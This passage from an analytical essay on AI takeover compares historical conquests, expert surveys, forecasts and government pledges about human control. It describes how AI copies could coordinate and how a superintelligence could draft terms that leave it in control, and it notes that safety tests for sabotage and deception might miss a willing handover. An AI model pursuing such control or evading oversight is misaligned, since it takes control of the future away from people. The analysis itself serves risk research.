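The newcomers in these cases were people or simple machines, and none could copy itself. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have conquered Mexico, because they would have lacked his experience. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, but he arrived more than a decade later and could be in only one place at a time. If one AI became very good at finding allies, copies of it could advise a thousand governments the next day.

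Barnett's comparison is also less reliable because an AI could be copied. A talented executive can run only a limited share of the economy, and large organisations waste effort on coordination. Those limits may partly explain why one holder rarely gets 80% of anything. But Barnett doubts that copies of an AI would automatically work together, since each might care about its own interests.

When kings and parliaments settled power peacefully, both sides could understand the bargains they made and usually notice when the other side broke them. A superintelligence might use its greater intelligence to write terms that met every human demand and still left it in control.

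A single case can show that something is possible. In Belgium, a ruler lost power while the constitution stayed the same, and in Spain, an assembly voted itself out of existence. But estimating how likely AI is to take over requires adjusting for what is new about AI. Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. No past case shows how large the adjustment should be. Suppose one person starts with a 1% chance of takeover and another with 20%, and both think that superintelligence and copying multiply the odds by ten. The first ends up at about 9% and the second at 71%. If they multiplied the odds by a hundred instead, they would reach 50% and 96%.

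## Surveys, forecasts and what governments say

Past cases can't tell us how likely AI is to take over, so researchers have asked specialists for their estimates. Most surveys cover only the overall danger. In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked specialists how that danger divides between different routes (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

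They wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Each was to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that it had happened in each of these ways:

- One hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence turn on people, who die out or lose all influence over the future.
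- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

Of the five named scenarios, the one about easy-to-measure goals is the closest to a slow takeover that nobody plans. It comes from the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "something else".

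Although these medians are similar, the researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. On average, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. That figure would have been about 28 if the researchers had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Their median confidence in their own answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

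These researchers had to leave out of the slow scenario any case in which AIs also took over in one of the first two ways, so its low figure doesn't show that they thought a peaceful loss of control unlikely. A researcher who, like Christiano, expected a robot takeover soon after people lost control would have counted the whole sequence under influence-seeking AIs, even if the loss of control itself was peaceful.

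The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly, including any future in which people survive but their poor use of AI leaves them permanently and drastically short of their potential. A researcher who would welcome rule by a kind AI wouldn't count it as a catastrophe, and so would leave it out of their estimate. One reader pointed out that the definition even seemed to cover a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI could have prevented if somebody had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

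### Newer panels

The large expert panels of 2025 and 2026 don't ask whether a takeover would be peaceful or violent. They still provide some indirect evidence.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could change their own. The ratings covered the next five years and 24 risks, including misaligned AI, concentration of power and overreliance on AI.

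Assuming governments and companies did nothing new, the experts put the average probability of catastrophic results at 18% for concentration of power and about 17% for misaligned AI. With affordable precautions, these figures fell to 11% and 9%. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. A misaligned system that wiped out $100 billion of savings would count even if its owners quickly switched it off. Most of the risk from concentrated power would come from people, rather than AI, ruling other people.

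Overreliance is the closest of these three risks to a willing handover. It ranked 20th out of 24 for severity, but 8th when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only in their own fields, while everyone could choose their top three from the full list. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may miss some of what concerns people, and note that its thresholds may be easier to imagine for an attack than for a gradual social change.

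The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have good records of prediction, about the future of AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives its results from May and June 2026. The panel defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then.

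Under this definition, a peaceful takeover would count only if a great many people died soon afterwards. A takeover in which the AI gradually shrank the population, by paying couples to have only one child, might never count.

LEAP also asked about democracy, which is closer to the gradual route. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. People in those countries would lose a serious amount of influence, but again mostly to other humans. The question might also miss an AI takeover, because a country that still held elections might be rated a democracy even if AI made the decisions.

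### Estimates that answer different questions

Well-known people in AI often give a single number for the danger, and others compare these numbers even though they can refer to different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction and disempowerment in a single question: how probable is it that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some gave very high figures, which pulled the mean well above the median. An audience at Harvard later answered a slightly altered version before a talk on the subject, and its mean was 50.5%. The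 two means are hard to compare because the audience had chosen to attend and AI had improved a lot in the meantime.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects individuals' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

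Matthew Barnett puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10%, and he thinks one may be much more likely in the very long run. He gave this figure while arguing that a *violent* takeover is unlikely. In the same argument, he wrote about a time when people will hand control of the world to AIs, which he seemed to expect. His 10% therefore leaves out the peaceful route, although he may think it more likely than a violent takeover. One reader asked whether he meant 50 calendar years, since AIs that think very quickly could make far more than 50 years of progress in that time.

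Very few estimates cover the gradual route. Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecaster who gives a 40% probability to a process in the 2030s that would end with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. The process would probably be the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The 40% is four-fifths of the forecaster's total of 50%. It is an estimate of extinction, although the takeover might begin peacefully.

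| Who | Estimate | What it measures | Would a peaceful takeover count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | About 10% in 50 years | A catastrophic takeover, which he discusses as a violent one | No |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Only if people lost enough for it to be "severe" |
| Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic result | Unclear |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Unclear |
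| Forecaster quoted by Kulveit and colleagues | 40% in the 2030s | Automation that leads to extinction | Only if everyone later died |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 10% by 2100 | More than 10% of people dying within five years | Only if many people died soon afterwards |

One person could give very different answers to these questions while holding the same beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a violent takeover this century, a 60% chance of a peaceful one and a 30% chance of none. She also thinks that half of violent takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and that a tenth of peaceful ones would later do the same. She would answer Barnett's question with 10% and LEAP's with 11%. Her answer to the 2023 question would be 70% if she considered any permanent loss of control severe, but 16% if she considered it severe only when it involved violence or mass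 death.

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths is different again, because it assumes a takeover has happened. To use it, a reader would first need the probability of the kind of takeover he describes.

Forecasters could avoid much of this confusion by answering three questions separately: whether AI would use force to gain control, whether people could still take it back, and how people would live afterwards.

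### What the public would accept

Polls on rule by AI give mixed results, partly because the questions differ. *European Tech Insights* (2021), a survey by IE University in Spain, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51% of respondents were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of UK respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

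An AI with some of the seats in a parliament wouldn't have taken over, because the other members could outvote it and a later parliament could remove it. People may also have been comparing an imaginary, honest machine with politicians they disliked. In the more recent Blue Rose Research survey, most Americans rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, which is closer to a takeover. Neither poll measures what people would say after ten years of good government by an AI.

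Americans also tend to want slower development. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025, and 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Both organisations campaign for limits on AI, so they had a stake in the results.

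People who want AI to arrive more slowly may still hand decisions to it once it is here. A voter who fears what AI companies are building may still ask a chatbot how to vote. People who want a slowdown also don't necessarily expect a disaster. In the LEAP survey, the typical member of the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62%.

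### Would "human control" cover consent?

In late 2026 several leaders said that people must stay in control of AI. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he fears AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on four safeguards next year: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

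Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

China's president, Xi Jinping, made a similar appeal when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two had already agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing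 AI safety.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a more specific agreement the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

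Bessent's version would do little to prevent a willing handover. Sam Altman's imagined president, who follows advice he can't understand, would still be "involved" in launching an attack if he signed the order. A government could also replace nearly all its soldiers with machines without breaking the agreement, and the agreement doesn't cover the economy.

Burnham's version is stricter because, if people must *always* be able to step in, they can't permanently give up that ability, even by a unanimous vote. But a ministry that followed an AI's advice every day could say it was complying, because its officials could overrule the AI whenever they wanted. That would be true only while they still knew enough to recognise bad advice. The four safeguards also don't limit how much property an AI can control or how many decisions people can leave to it. The imaginary farmland buyer could acquire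 a country's fields through human directors without obviously breaking any of these safeguards.

Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This could conflict with his main principle. If a party won an election by promising to let an AI run the economy permanently, either the voters wouldn't get what they had chosen or people would lose control. Most constitutions already limit what a majority can do, so a ban on irreversible handovers wouldn't be unusual.

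International advisers define loss of control broadly enough to include a willing handover. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that commonly discussed scenarios require an AI to use its abilities to undermine human control. In a willing handover, the AI might only have to do its job well, so a government that prepared for the commonly discussed scenarios by testing its models for sabotage and deception could find nothing wrong.

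Even a principle that clearly covered consent would be hard to enforce. Fujimoto and Benz warn that military commanders might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority. They want researchers to define gradual disempowerment more precisely and then look for it in records collected over many years.

Governments can still act when they decide that a particular AI is dangerous. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a harder step than OpenAI's voluntary pauses because it took models away from people who could already use them. But the order covered only one company's models and didn't affect Americans' access, so it didn't show whether the US could manage without them.
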